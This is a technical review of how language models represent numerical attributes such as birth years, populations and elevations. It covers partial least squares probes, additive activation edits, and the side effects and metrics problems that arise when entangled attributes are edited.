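# Editing Entangled Numerical Attributes Inside Language Models

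## Numerical attributes, hidden states and edits

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Models trained on enough text can answer factual questions, including many about numerical attributes, which are numbers that belong to an entity, such as a person's birth year, a town's population or a village's elevation. Researchers can often read such a number from the model's internal activations before the model has written anything, and they can make the model give a different number by changing those activations. However, the attributes are entangled, so an edit that makes a person's birth year later tends to make the death year later too. Unrelated numbers elsewhere in the prompt can also alter either year.

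### From the question to a hidden state

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, "In what year was Karl Popper born?" It correctly answered 1902.

To answer a question, the model first splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors one layer at a time. Within a layer, attention brings information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a small feed-forward network transforms each vector separately. Both add their results to the existing vector. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's vector to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and runs again. Llama 2 writes numbers one digit at a time,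 so it takes four rounds to write 1902.

A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. In Llama 2 13B it has 5,120 coordinates. Every token has a hidden state at every layer, so anyone looking for the birth year has to choose a token and a layer. Heinzerling and Inui used the last token of the name, about three tenths of the way through the layers. By then attention may have combined "Karl" with "Popper". The hidden state there cannot reflect the word "born", however, because attention runs only backwards and "born" comes after the name. Their question about death years, "In what year did ... die?", differs from the birth question up to the end of the name only in using "did" instead of "was". That alone is reason to expect the two questions to produce rather similar hidden states at that token.

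Researchers look for a direction that tracks the birth year, rather than a single coordinate that holds it. A direction is a vector v of length one in the same 5,120-dimensional space. The dot product of v and a hidden state h gives the position of h along v. If the hidden states for people with later birth years lie further along v, that position is a reading of the birth year, up to scale and offset. A probe is a simple model trained to produce such readings. A few directions together span a subspace, the set of all changes to a hidden state that one can make by combining them.

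### Finding directions with partial least squares

To find a birth-year direction, Heinzerling and Inui sampled 1,000 well-known people from the Wikidata database and asked the model when each was born. They stacked the hidden states as the rows of a matrix X and collected the years the model gave, even when they were wrong, in a vector Y.

With 5,120 coordinates and only 1,000 people, an ordinary linear regression can match all 1,000 years exactly and still be useless for the next person. Partial least squares (PLS) gets round this by first reducing X to a handful of directions and then regressing on those. Wold et al. (2001), in *PLS-regression*, describe it as a linear method for relating two data matrices that also models the structure within each. For a single target such as the birth year, and after subtracting the means from X and Y, the procedure in scikit-learn's *Cross decomposition*,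 a documentation page for the software library that Heinzerling and Inui used, comes down to this:

1. Find the unit vector w for which the scores t = Xw have the greatest covariance with Y. The solution is proportional to XᵀY, which weights each coordinate by its covariance with the year.
2. Regress X on the scores t, which yields a vector of loadings p, and subtract the fitted part tpᵀ from X.
3. Repeat on what is left until there are k directions.

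The result is a weight matrix W with k columns and a score matrix T = XW with k numbers per person. A regression from T to Y then gives the predicted years, Ŷ = TCᵀ, where C holds one coefficient per direction. From the second direction on, the procedure finds each raw vector in a matrix from which it has already subtracted something, so W has to contain corrected versions of these vectors if T = XW is to hold for the original hidden states. "The second PLS direction" can therefore mean either the raw or the corrected vector, which matters to anybody who wants to edit with these directions.

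The usual score for such a prediction is R², the coefficient of determination:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the actual number for entity i, ŷᵢ the prediction and ȳ the mean. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always guesses the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

Principal component analysis (PCA) also reduces X to a few directions, but it keeps those along which the hidden states vary most, without using Y. Hidden states vary for many reasons unrelated to birth year, such as a person's profession or nationality, so PCA may produce many other directions before the ones that predict the year. *Principal Component Regression vs Partial Least Squares Regression*, a scikit-learn example, shows this with 500 points that have two features and a target that depends on the direction in which the points vary least. One PCA component gives an R² of −0.026, while one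 PLS component gives 0.658. Using both PCA components raises R² to 0.673, because the second component is the direction that predicts the target.

Language models show a larger gap of the same kind. Heinzerling and Inui got their best fits with 2 to 17 PLS components, depending on the model and attribute, and report that the PCA subspaces in earlier work had 50 to 100 dimensions. For birth years in Llama 2 13B, seven components gave an R² of 0.91, and four were enough to reach 95% of that. Elevation was much harder to predict, with an R² of 0.43. When they shuffled the labels, the method found no predictive subspace, so PLS was unlikely to be fitting noise. But a year is a single number and doesn't need four or seven dimensions, so the subspace may also encode something else.

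R² is the wrong score when a probe for one attribute is applied to another. If a birth-year probe, applied to death years, puts everyone in the right order but 70 years too early, and the true death years have a standard deviation of 50 years, R² is 1 − 70²/50² = −0.96 despite the perfect ordering. Spearman rank correlation avoids this by replacing every value with its rank and correlating the ranks, so it equals 1 whenever one quantity always rises with the other, whatever the scale or offset. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, use it for this reason when they compare attributes. Heinzerling and Inui use it for edits, correlating the strength of the edit with the year the model then gives. A value near 1 there means that stronger edits reliably produce later years, but it doesn't measure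 how many years each step adds.

None of these scores shows that the model uses the direction a probe has found. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested this on birth years in the smaller Llama 2 7B, with 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. They took one person's hidden state, replaced its position along a probe's direction with the position of another person's hidden state, and checked whether the predicted decade changed to the other person's. An ordinary least squares probe had the lowest prediction error of the methods they compared, but swapping along its direction left the mean squared error against the new decade at 13.7, the same as with no swap. A probe with a ridge penalty λ, which discourages large weights, reduced it to 7.1. This lowered the root-mean-square error from about 3.7 decades to 2.7, so even this direction moved the output only part of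 the way.

Their explanation rests on a short formula. Along each principal direction of the hidden states, with n people in the sample, the weight in the probe is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

Without a penalty, a direction in which the hidden states hardly vary has a denominator near zero, so even a small chance covariance with the year gives it a very large weight. As λ grows, the variance matters less and the weights approach proportionality to the covariances. By step 1 above, this limit is also the first PLS direction if the coordinates of X are left unscaled, so the first PLS direction is well protected against this failure. That doesn't mean PLS finds the best direction for editing. Emneby and colleagues found that increasing the penalty improved the swaps up to a point and then made them worse, and PLS was not among the three methods they compared.

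### The additive edit

The basic edit adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden state while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The layers above process h′ in place of h. The coefficient α is the edit strength, and its sign sets whether the edit is meant to raise or lower the number. The formula leaves four choices to the experimenter.

*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) edits at an intermediate layer so that the remaining layers can work the change into the answer, though its edits target behaviours, not numbers. Heinzerling and Inui varied the layer and token they edited in Llama 2 7B and found that birth years responded best between 0.2 and 0.4 of the depth. They then used 0.3 for every model and attribute, so the depth for populations and elevations was chosen from results on birth years, in a search they call cursory. They also edited five neighbouring layers at once, because later layers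 can partly undo a change made in only one.

The layer at which an edit is made can change the resulting number. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) gives a small example, though it concerns numbers that Qwen3-4B picks freely, not attributes of entities. The unedited model chose 17. Edits at layers 28 and 35 both changed the first digit to 2, but the layer 28 edit produced 27 and the layer 35 edit produced 24. The earlier edit also alters what the model stores for use when it writes the second digit. The later edit comes after the model has stored this information, so it affects only the digit being written.

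The experimenter also chooses which tokens to edit. Heinzerling and Inui edited the last token of the name together with up to two tokens before it and one after. The direction can also come from a method other than PLS. A common alternative, as *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) notes, is to take the difference between the mean hidden states of two contrasting groups. For birth years, the groups could be people born early and people born late.

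Strength is the least settled of the four. Heinzerling and Inui had no principled way to choose α, so they tried 80 values across the range of positions their training entities occupied along the direction. The edit adds α to an entity's existing position, so the result can fall outside that range. *VERS* (2026), which edits reasoning models and does not deal with numerical attributes, sets strength relative to the length of the hidden state, so α = 1 adds a vector as long as the state. Values of α from different papers therefore cannot be compared directly.

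An edit of this kind lasts only for the run and does not change the model's weights. Knowledge editing does change the weights, so that an altered fact persists in later prompts. In one example from *SUIT* (2025), the edit changes the developer of Chrome from Google to Apple. Rewriting the prompt leaves the weights alone and changes hidden states indirectly, through the tokens that attention draws on. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats prompting as a form of activation editing whose strength differs from token to token, which seems right as far as the hidden states are concerned. In practice, though, an experimenter who rewrites the prompt controls the words rather than the vector added to the hidden states.

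### Three meanings of entanglement

Birth year and death year are entangled in at least three senses. First, they are correlated in the world. Takagi and colleagues measured a Spearman correlation of 0.964 across 12,578 people in Wikidata. Second, they may share a subspace inside the model, so that a probe for one also picks up the other. Takagi and colleagues hypothesise that numerical attributes in general overlap in this way, as magnitudes. Third, editing one may have the side effect of changing the model's answer about the other. Heinzerling and Inui's birth-year edits changed death-year answers with a mean Spearman correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.84 for birth-year answers.

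None of these three facts implies either of the others, as a few hypothetical models show.

A model could store birth year along one direction, b, and death year along an orthogonal direction, d, with later layers that read each year only from its own direction. The two attributes would then share no subspace, and an edit exactly along b would not change the death-year answer, even though people's birth and death years are correlated. Attributes can therefore be correlated in the world without being entangled in either of the other two senses.

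Suppose someone fits PLS to birth years in the same model. Assume that birth and death years vary by the same amount along their directions, that their correlation is 0.96, and that nothing else in the hidden state covaries with them. The first PLS direction is then proportional to b + 0.96d, because the covariance of death year with birth year is 0.96 times the variance of birth year. An edit along this direction moves the death year 96% as far as the birth year. This side effect comes from how the direction was estimated, not from shared storage of the two years.

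Side effects can also arise without overlap if later layers compute a death year from the birth year. Heinzerling and Inui note that one could argue an edit to the birth year should affect the death year, because human lifespans tie the two together. Some of their edits made the model give 2012 as the birth year of Popper, who died in 1994. If the model still gave 1994 as his death year, the edit would pass a strict test of isolation, but the model's answers would put his death before his birth.

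A shared subspace, for its part, needs no correlation among the people one happens to study. Suppose a model does write both years into one plane, and take a sample of people chosen so that birth year is no guide to death year. The correlation is gone, but the plane is where it was, and edits in it can have the same side effects as before. (Correlations in the training text may well be why the plane exists. That is a claim about its origin.)

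Overlap does not guarantee a side effect either. The later layers might read birth year along one line in the plane and death year along the line perpendicular to it, or they might not use the overlapping part at all, like the inert directions that Emneby and colleagues found. As *Beyond the Readout* (2026) puts it, "Geometry alone does not establish functional use". Its experiment, which used two-digit numbers rather than attributes of entities, also shows that checking only the next token can miss an effect. Changing one component of the hidden state from that of a number like 47 to that of a number like 43 lowered the probability of the first digit only from 0.979 to 0.971. At the second digit, the probability of the original digit fell from 0.33 to 0.06, and that of the substitute rose from 0.06 to 0.32.

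### Two aims for an edit

Editing methods pursue two aims. The more familiar is to change one attribute while keeping the others fixed. RAVEL, a benchmark for this, uses cases such as moving Paris from France to Japan while the model still gives French as the city's language. According to *AdaptiveK* (2025), RAVEL's isolation score measures how well an edit preserves the other attributes. Those attributes are categorical; a numerical counterpart would be to change Popper's birth year to 1929 and leave his death year at 1994, or to let the death year shift by an amount the experimenter chooses.

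The other aim is to keep a number from shifting when irrelevant numbers appear in the prompt. In one of Takagi and colleagues' prompts, a question about the area of Sapporo follows four questions and answers about other places, whose areas all lie between 120 and 135. If the model's figure for Sapporo moves towards those values, the change is called a context-driven shift. Correcting it differs from changing Popper's birth year because the experimenter doesn't choose the size of the change. The experimenter must first estimate the shift, which varies from prompt to prompt, and then cancel it.

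Neither of the two studies that document these problems for numerical attributes provides a remedy. Takagi and colleagues used probes and prompts but tested no edits. Heinzerling and Inui made edits along directions fitted to one attribute at a time, and left open whether the regression itself could include a constraint against side effects.

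## Editing along a single direction, and what else changes

Most of the evidence on side effects between numerical attributes comes from Heinzerling and Inui, who fitted directions to several attributes and edited along them. The directions predict most of the attributes well, but a direction that predicts an attribute accurately may not be the one that changes it most reliably. Edits along these directions also tend to change the model's answers about other attributes, including some with no obvious connection to the one being edited.

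### Fitting six attributes

The six attributes are birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each, Heinzerling and Inui drew 1,000 entities from the most prominent 10% in Wikidata, with prominence judged by the length of an entity's Wikipedia article and its number of connections in the database. They asked the model short English questions, such as "How high is Sondrio?" The samples contain some oddities, such as a death year of 2263 for the fictional character Spock.

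They fitted PLS to the hidden states at the last token of each name. They did this for the two Llama 2 models and two other open models, Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B. The best R² for each attribute was as follows.

| Attribute | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Falcon 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Death year | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Latitude | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
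| Longitude | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Population | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.23 |

In Llama 2 13B, every attribute except elevation reaches an R² of at least 0.79. Across all four models, two to six directions are enough to reach 95% of the best R², and two or three are enough for 80%. The two Llama models never differ by more than 0.06 in R², so the fits give no reason to expect one to be easier to edit than the other.

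### Karl Popper's birth year

To test whether these directions also affect the answers, Heinzerling and Inui first defined a monotonic representation. For three people with different birth years, this means that subtracting the earliest-born person's hidden state from each of the other two gives positive multiples of one vector u, with the larger multiple for the person born last. No real trio will satisfy this exactly, because their hidden states also differ in profession, nationality and much else. Heinzerling and Inui therefore added u to one person's hidden state in increasing amounts and checked whether the years in the answers increased too. The definition concerns only order, so equal steps along u don't have to add equal numbers of years.

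For each attribute, they edited 100 entities not used in the fit, at 80 strengths, over the window of five layers and up to four tokens. In the question about Popper, the window includes the word "born" as well as the name.

The next table shows some of Llama 2 13B's answers about Popper after edits along four of the PLS components. Strengths of 1 and −1 stand for the two ends of the range that Heinzerling and Inui tried.

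| Edit strength | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 4 | Component 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 1955 | 1980 | 2012 |
| 0.8 | 1941 | 1955 | 1984 | 2012 |
| 0.7 | 1941 | 1955 | 1980 | 1968 |
| 0.4 | 1932 | 1930 | 1958 | 1957 |
| 0.2 | 1902 | 1902 | 1934 | 1929 |
| 0 (no edit) | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 |
| −0.1 | 1887 | 1902 | 1902 | 1882 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1902 | 1887 | 1882 |
| −0.8 | 1888 | 1902 | 1887 | 1880 |
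| −1.0 | 1815 | 1902 | 1858 | 1880 |
| Rank correlation | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The first component covaries with birth year more than any other, but edits along the fourth and fifth change the year more steadily. Along the first, an edit of −0.5 moves Popper's birth year back to 1619, while an edit of −0.8 moves it forward again to 1888. The sixth component, not in the table, scores only 0.39.

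The second component shows how lenient the rank correlation is. Negative edits along it have no effect, so it can move the model's answer for Popper's birth year later but not earlier. Of the 21 edit strengths that Heinzerling and Inui list, 13 leave the answer at 1902. The score is still 0.87, because it is lowered far more by steps in the wrong direction than by steps with no effect.

Increasing the edit strength along the fifth component never moves the answer in the wrong direction, and the component's score is below 1 only because some answers repeat. But the effect is uneven. The strongest positive edit adds 110 years, the strongest negative edit removes 22, and the answer jumps by 44 years between strengths of 0.7 and 0.8. Being the best of six components for one man is also too little evidence to adopt it for everyone. Heinzerling and Inui conclude only that the component most closely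 related to the year does not necessarily produce the most monotonic edits.

### The population of Zittau

Population edits can produce much larger errors and still score just as well. The unedited model gave the population of Zittau, a town in eastern Germany, as 40,000. The smallest positive edit listed, 0.1, raised this to 10 million. Edits from 0.2 to 0.4 raised it to 1.3 billion, and edits of 0.5 or more raised it to 7.5 billion, about the world's population when the model's training texts were written.

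Edits in the other direction had modest effects. An edit of −0.1 left the answer at 40,000, edits of −0.2 and −0.3 lowered it to 25,000, and an edit of −1.0 lowered it to 12,000. The entire downward range divided the population by a little over three, whereas one small step up multiplied it by 250. The rank correlation is 0.98, the same as for the fifth component of Popper's birth year.

Heinzerling and Inui suspect that the jumps come from how the model splits numbers into tokens and how often certain figures, such as the populations of China and the world, appear in its training text. They also note that the edit changed the format of the answer from digits to a number with the word "million". An edit to hidden states at the name can thus change several tokens of the answer together.

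In Llama 2 13B, the average rank correlations for the edits over 100 entities were 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for elevation and 0.90 for the year a person's career began, which was not among the original six attributes. The correlations were lower for population (0.65) and longitude (0.55). Heinzerling and Inui take the low values as a sign that the model encodes these attributes less well.

The fits don't support that reading, because elevation has by far the worst R² and one of the highest edit scores, while longitude has an R² of 0.79 and the lowest edit score of the five. The wrap-around at 180 degrees may partly explain longitude's low score, since a place just past the line gets a large negative number instead of a large positive one. If the edit makes the model produce a larger number of whatever kind the question calls for, it can raise elevations steadily even though the hidden state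 contains little information about how high the place is.

### Side effects between attributes

To measure side effects, Heinzerling and Inui edited along one attribute's direction and asked the model about another. For example, they might add multiples of the birth-year direction and ask when the person died. They correlated the edit strengths with the answers as before and averaged over 100 entities. They repeated this for every pair of attributes, after adding three attributes to the original six. The results form a matrix with the intended effects on the diagonal and the side effects elsewhere.

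| Model | Mean intended effect | Mean side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.65 ± 0.12 | 0.53 ± 0.11 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.85 ± 0.07 | 0.58 ± 0.18 |

So in the 7B model, an edit affects its target attribute hardly more consistently than it affects the others. The 13B model is more selective because its intended effects are stronger, though its side effects are, if anything, slightly larger. Some of the 13B model's side effects are large, with birth-year edits correlating more strongly with death-year answers (0.68) than longitude edits do with longitude answers (0.55).

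The averages for the 13B model are hard to reconcile with the results for single attributes. If nine attributes average 0.85, and two of them are longitude at 0.55 and population at 0.65, the standard deviation must be at least about 0.14, twice the figure given. The two sets of numbers may have been averaged differently. The five individual values quoted above average 0.76. If the true average is closer to that, the gap between intended effects and side effects in the 13B model shrinks from 0.27 to 0.18. It would still exceed the 7B model's gap of 0.12, but the contrast between the models would be much weaker.

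A larger problem is that none of these correlations measures how far an answer moved. Suppose an edit is applied at 21 evenly spaced strengths, and the model gives Popper's death year as 1993 at the lowest seven, 1994 at the next seven and 1995 at the highest seven. The total shift is only two years, but the rank correlation is 0.94, which is higher than the average for intended edits to birth years. Someone editing birth years therefore can't tell from a side effect of 0.68 whether death years move nearly as far as birth years, move by only a year or two, or move a lot for some people and haphazardly for others.

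A rank correlation is undefined when the model's answer never changes, and Heinzerling and Inui don't explain how they treat such cases. If they left them out, the mean side effect would cover only entities whose answers changed, and would be too high. Counting the unchanged answers as zero correlation would avoid this.

A more informative number would be the change in the death-year answer for each year of change in the birth-year answer. The published matrix is compatible with a value of 0.02, which would make the side effect negligible for most purposes. It is also compatible with 0.96, the value in the earlier hypothetical model where a fitted direction mixes the two years. In that case, an edit to the birth year would change the death-year answer almost as much as the birth-year answer.

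### Generic and specific subspaces

Heinzerling and Inui explain the difference between the two models with a hypothesis that they say needs more work. In Llama 2 7B, different attributes may share a subspace that encodes a generic range from small to large, which later layers turn into a year, a population or a height depending on the question. Llama 2 13B may combine such a generic subspace with others that are specific to single attributes and closer to orthogonal.

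The generic part is worth taking seriously partly because many of the pairs in the matrix are unrelated. Birth and death years are linked through human lifespans, but a town has no birth year, and adding a person's birth-year direction to a town's hidden state should not change its population. At least half the pairs match an attribute of people with an attribute of places. Even if the 7B model's side effects between attributes of the same kind of entity were as strong as its average intended effect, 0.65, the mixed pairs would have to average about 0.4 to bring the overall mean to 0.53, and lifespans cannot explain side effects between people and places.

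Real-world correlations between attributes of places don't obviously help explain the side effects either. Heinzerling and Inui mention that higher places tend to have smaller populations. If side effects followed this pattern, an edit that raised elevations would lower populations, and the negative correlation would pull the average down.

The experimenters ran controls with shuffled labels and random vectors for the fits, but they did not test edits along a random direction. It is therefore hard to say how much of a side effect comes from using a direction that encodes magnitude, and how much any sizeable edit at those layers would cause. A random edit should not raise numbers consistently, so I would not expect it to explain a mean of 0.53, but the size of its contribution is unknown.

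There is less evidence for the specific claim that the larger model separates its attributes better, which comes from two models of one family. Heinzerling and Inui tuned the edit on the smaller 7B model, so tuning doesn't explain the difference. But a single comparison can't show whether size does.

They also ask whether changes along a generic direction would be absolute or relative. An edit that adds 100 years to a birth year might add 100 metres to an elevation, or it might add 1,000 metres because elevations cover a wider range. Rank correlations cannot distinguish these outcomes, since both put the answers in the same order.

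### Comparing two people

Heinzerling and Inui also left open whether a model uses the same directions when it compares two entities. They studied this with El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024), where the model answers yes-or-no questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" The main experiments used the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B and covered birth years, death years and latitudes. Further tests on Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, covered only birth years.

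El-Shangiti and colleagues began with 5,000 entities and dropped those whose number Llama 3 got wrong when asked directly. They made 5,000 comparison questions from the rest. With the best of ten wordings, the model answered 75.6% of the birth questions correctly, 74.8% of the death questions and 56.0% of the latitude questions. They then fitted five PLS components to the hidden states at the ends of the names, using comparisons the model got right, and got an R² above 0.8 for all three attributes.

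The edit adds a multiple of the first component, scaled to length one, to the hidden state at the last token of the second name. The first name stays as it is. To score an edit, El-Shangiti and colleagues count the share of answers that change:

EI = (1/N) Σ 𝟙[f(xᵢ) ≠ f′(xᵢ)]

Here f(xᵢ) is the unedited model's answer to question i, f′(xᵢ) is the answer after the edit, and the indicator 𝟙 equals 1 when the two differ. They calculated this share at each layer and compared it with the share for a direction drawn at random from a normal distribution.

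For birth and death years in Llama 3, the PLS direction flipped clearly more answers than the random direction. For latitude, the gap was narrower. The effect appeared only in roughly the first half of the layers. In Mistral, it peaked around layer 11 of 32 and disappeared around layer 16. In Qwen2.5, it had two nearly equal peaks, near layers 3 and 12 of 28, and disappeared abruptly around layer 16. The effect probably ends there because the relevant information has already moved from the name to later tokens, so changing the name's representation no longer changes the answer. This timing agrees reasonably well with the finding that birth-year answers respond best at 0.2 to 0.4 of the model's depth.

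These results are good evidence that the model uses the direction, or something it overlaps with, to make the comparison. They are weaker evidence that the edit changes a birth year, because the score counts every flipped answer, whether or not the new year should flip it. In the example, the correct answer is yes because Cristiano Ronaldo was born in 1985 and Lionel Messi in 1987. Moving Messi's birth year to 1980 should change the answer to no, but moving it to 2020 should not change it. An edit that made the model say yes to everything would flip every no, and would score 0.5 if there were equal numbers of yes and no answers.

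Counting only flips in the expected direction wouldn't be enough, because a very strong edit that did move Messi's birth year later would also turn every no into a yes. Two further checks would separate the cases. If the edit changes a year, answers about pairs with close birth years should flip at weaker edit strengths than answers about pairs with distant ones. The same edit should also push the answers the other way when the question asks who was born after whom.

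The random direction is also a weak control. In a space of several thousand dimensions, it will have almost no overlap with the few directions along which hidden states vary most, so the model may barely respond to edits along it. The PLS direction for another attribute would be a more informative control. Birth-year edits strongly affect death-year answers in Llama 2 13B, so edits along a death-year direction might well flip many birth comparisons too. If they did, the model could be comparing positions along a generic scale.

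The latitude result is particularly hard to interpret because the model's answers were close to random before editing. Suppose the model answers some questions reliably and the rest at random, with even odds of being right. At an accuracy of 56%, it would answer 12% of the questions reliably, and almost four in five of its correct answers would be lucky. For birth years, the same calculation gives about one in three. Keeping only correct answers doesn't remove the lucky ones, and a small push in any direction may be enough to flip a nearly random answer. El-Shangiti and colleagues suggest that the direction may not matter much for latitude and connect this to the near-random answers.

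Qwen2.5 has a similar problem with birth years. It gave the right year for at most 41% of people, and its accuracy on comparisons ranged from 3.8% to 58.1% depending on the wording. Guessing on a yes-or-no question would score far higher than 3.8%, so many answers were probably not in the form the scoring required. A change in an answer's form could then also count as a flip. El-Shangiti and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends heavily on the edit strength, and that they did not explore how sensitive it is to this choice.

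### Later edits, and the age of the models

Two studies from 2026 return to years in Llama 2 7B. Emneby and colleagues, whose swaps of birth decades showed that an accurate probe can find a useless direction, measured how far the answer moved as well as the order. They gave the model a sentence that stopped at "was born in 19", so the next digit gave the decade. They tested the directions from probes and one from distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction by trying swaps and adjusting the direction until the output changes as intended.

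Even this direction left a mean squared error of 6.4, or a typical error of about 2.5 decades, which is only a little below the better probe's 7.1. Since the training aimed at precisely this outcome, a better direction at the same place seems unlikely to help much. The remaining error may come from changing only one direction at one token in one layer. Heinzerling and Inui edited more layers and tokens, but they also thought single directions were probably too simple, because their fits needed several.

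Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, replaces the straight line with a curve. The data are 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, half for fitting and half for testing. An ordinary probe predicts the release year z itself from the hidden state. Modell's probe also learns which functions of the year, f₁(z), f₂(z) and so on, the hidden states predict best, and then estimates a vector uₖ for each. The position of a year is the sum

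φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … + u_d f_d(z)

As z runs from 1950 to 2020, φ(z) traces a curve through a d-dimensional subspace. The learned functions approximately separate the decades. By adding vectors that follow this curve at a given layer, Modell could influence the model to complete a prompt about a work's release with a chosen year.

This gives finer control over where an edit goes, but it does not by itself address side effects. The derivation assumes that the year is statistically independent of everything else in the hidden state. But the release years of works are not independent of their creators' birth years, and birth years are certainly not independent of death years. The method estimates each vector uₖ by regressing the hidden states on fₖ(z), so the vector will also capture whatever else varies with the year. Editing a birth year along a fitted curve would probably change the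 death year too, just as editing along a fitted straight line can.

Most work on newer models has fitted numerical attributes without editing them. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) fitted PLS models with one and two components to birth years and populations in Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B, both from 2024. No one seems to have published an edit of an entity's numerical attribute in a model released in 2025 or 2026, or repeated the full side-effect matrix on any model newer than Llama 2. The newest model in the edits described here is Qwen2.5, from 2024, which answers questions about birth years unreliably. It is therefore unknown whether current models, which are far more capable, represent numerical attributes more separately.

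## What probes show about shared number representations

Side effects between birth and death years have at least two possible causes. The model may store the two years in overlapping subspaces, or a direction fitted to one year may also capture the other because the two are correlated among the people in the sample. In models newer than Llama 2, Takagi and colleagues tested for overlap by training a probe on one attribute and applying it to another. The probes transferred well between years and much less well between most other attributes.

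### Applying one attribute's probe to another

Takagi and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 at 3 and 32 billion. They trained PLS probes on Heinzerling and Inui's samples of 1,000 entities per attribute and tested them on other entities from Wikidata. The test set contains 402 people, each with a birth year, a death year and the year they started work, and 777 places, each with an area, elevation, population, latitude and longitude.

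Some of these attributes are strongly correlated in the world. In larger Wikidata samples, the Spearman correlation is 0.964 between birth and death year, 0.980 between birth year and start of work, and 0.849 between death year and start of work. Among places, the strongest correlation is 0.574, between area and population. The next strongest is −0.286, between population and latitude, so places further north tend to have fewer people.

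These figures depend heavily on which entities are in the sample. The three correlations between years come from different sets of people and could not all hold in one set, because if two of them are 0.964 and 0.980, the third has to be at least 0.89. The correlations also depend on the range of dates. If birth years have a standard deviation of 50 years and lifespans vary independently with a standard deviation of 15, birth and death year correlate at 0.96 overall, but at only about 0.19 among people born within a single decade.

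The prompt was either a name alone, such as "Texas", or a question, such as "What is the area of Texas?" The probe read the hidden state at the last token. By that point, a model given the question had already processed which attribute the question asked for, whereas a name alone is the same prompt for every attribute. To apply a birth-year probe to death years, Takagi and colleagues ran it on the hidden states from the question about when each person died, then correlated its predictions with the true death years.

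For each probe, they averaged the results over the five combinations of layer and number of PLS components that gave the highest R² on the probe's own attribute. The table shows the absolute rank correlations, with standard deviations across attributes or pairs of attributes.

| Model | Own attribute, question | Other attributes, question | Own attribute, name only | Other attributes, name only |
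|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.731 ± 0.115 | 0.196 ± 0.204 | 0.674 ± 0.131 | 0.178 ± 0.184 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.766 ± 0.110 | 0.207 ± 0.205 | 0.728 ± 0.108 | 0.190 ± 0.208 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.818 ± 0.088 | 0.251 ± 0.214 | 0.736 ± 0.133 | 0.206 ± 0.204 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.807 ± 0.092 | 0.291 ± 0.210 | 0.736 ± 0.124 | 0.196 ± 0.205 |

Asking the question improved each probe's predictions of its own attribute by 0.04 to 0.08 in every model. Its effect on transfer varied more. Average transfer rose from 0.196 to 0.291 in Llama 3.1 70B, but by less than 0.02 in the two Qwen models.

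The averages for transfer combine very different cases. Eight attributes form 56 ordered pairs, and the averages appear to include the 30 that pair an attribute of people with an attribute of places. Transfer was substantial between years and moderate between attributes of places. For the mixed pairs, it varied by model, with some moderate values in the Llama models. Because the averages use absolute values, a probe that ranks places in exactly the reverse order of population also counts as perfect transfer. If attributes share a scale of magnitude, the order should be the same, so the signs matter.

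### Partial correlation, fidelity and contamination

A birth-year probe that predicts when people started work may only be reading their birth years. To check for this, Takagi and colleagues used partial correlation, which measures how closely two quantities go together among entities that have the same value of a third. They calculated it from three rank correlations:

r(Ŷ, Y | Z) = [r(Ŷ, Y) − r(Ŷ, Z) · r(Y, Z)] / √[(1 − r(Ŷ, Z)²)(1 − r(Y, Z)²)]

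Here Ŷ is the probe's prediction, Y is the target attribute, and Z is the possible confounder. The numerator subtracts the correlation that would arise if Ŷ and Y were related only through Z.

Suppose a probe's predictions correlate at 0.80 with death year and at 0.85 with birth year, and the two years correlate at 0.96. The partial correlation between the predictions and death year, controlling for birth year, has a numerator of 0.80 − 0.85 × 0.96 = −0.016 and a denominator of √(0.2775 × 0.0784) ≈ 0.1475, which gives about −0.11. Once we know the birth year, the predictions add almost no information about death year, despite the 0.80 correlation, and the weak relationship that remains is negative. If the first correlation were 0.83, the result would be +0.09. When a confounder is this strongly correlated with the target, small differences in the ordinary correlations can change the sign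 of the partial correlation.

Takagi and colleagues define two measures for a probe trained on attribute s and compared with attribute t:

- Attribute fidelity is r(Ŷₛ, Yₛ | Yₜ). The probe reads hidden states from questions about s, and the score shows how well it tracks s with t held fixed.
- Attribute contamination is r(Ŷₜ, Yₜ | Yₛ). The same probe reads hidden states from questions about t, and the score shows how well it tracks t with s held fixed.

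For a birth-year probe compared with start of work, fidelity is measured on questions about when people were born, and contamination on questions about when they started work. High contamination could mean that the probe's direction carries information about both attributes at once. It could also mean that the model represents whichever number is asked for along one common direction.

Fidelity scores for people and places aren't comparable. For example, a birth-year probe might have predictions that correlate at 0.9 with the true years and errors that are pure noise. If birth year and start of work correlate at 0.98, the probe's fidelity would be only about 0.38, because holding start of work fixed removes nearly all the variation in birth year. An equally accurate population probe would have a fidelity of 0.86, because population and area correlate at only 0.574.

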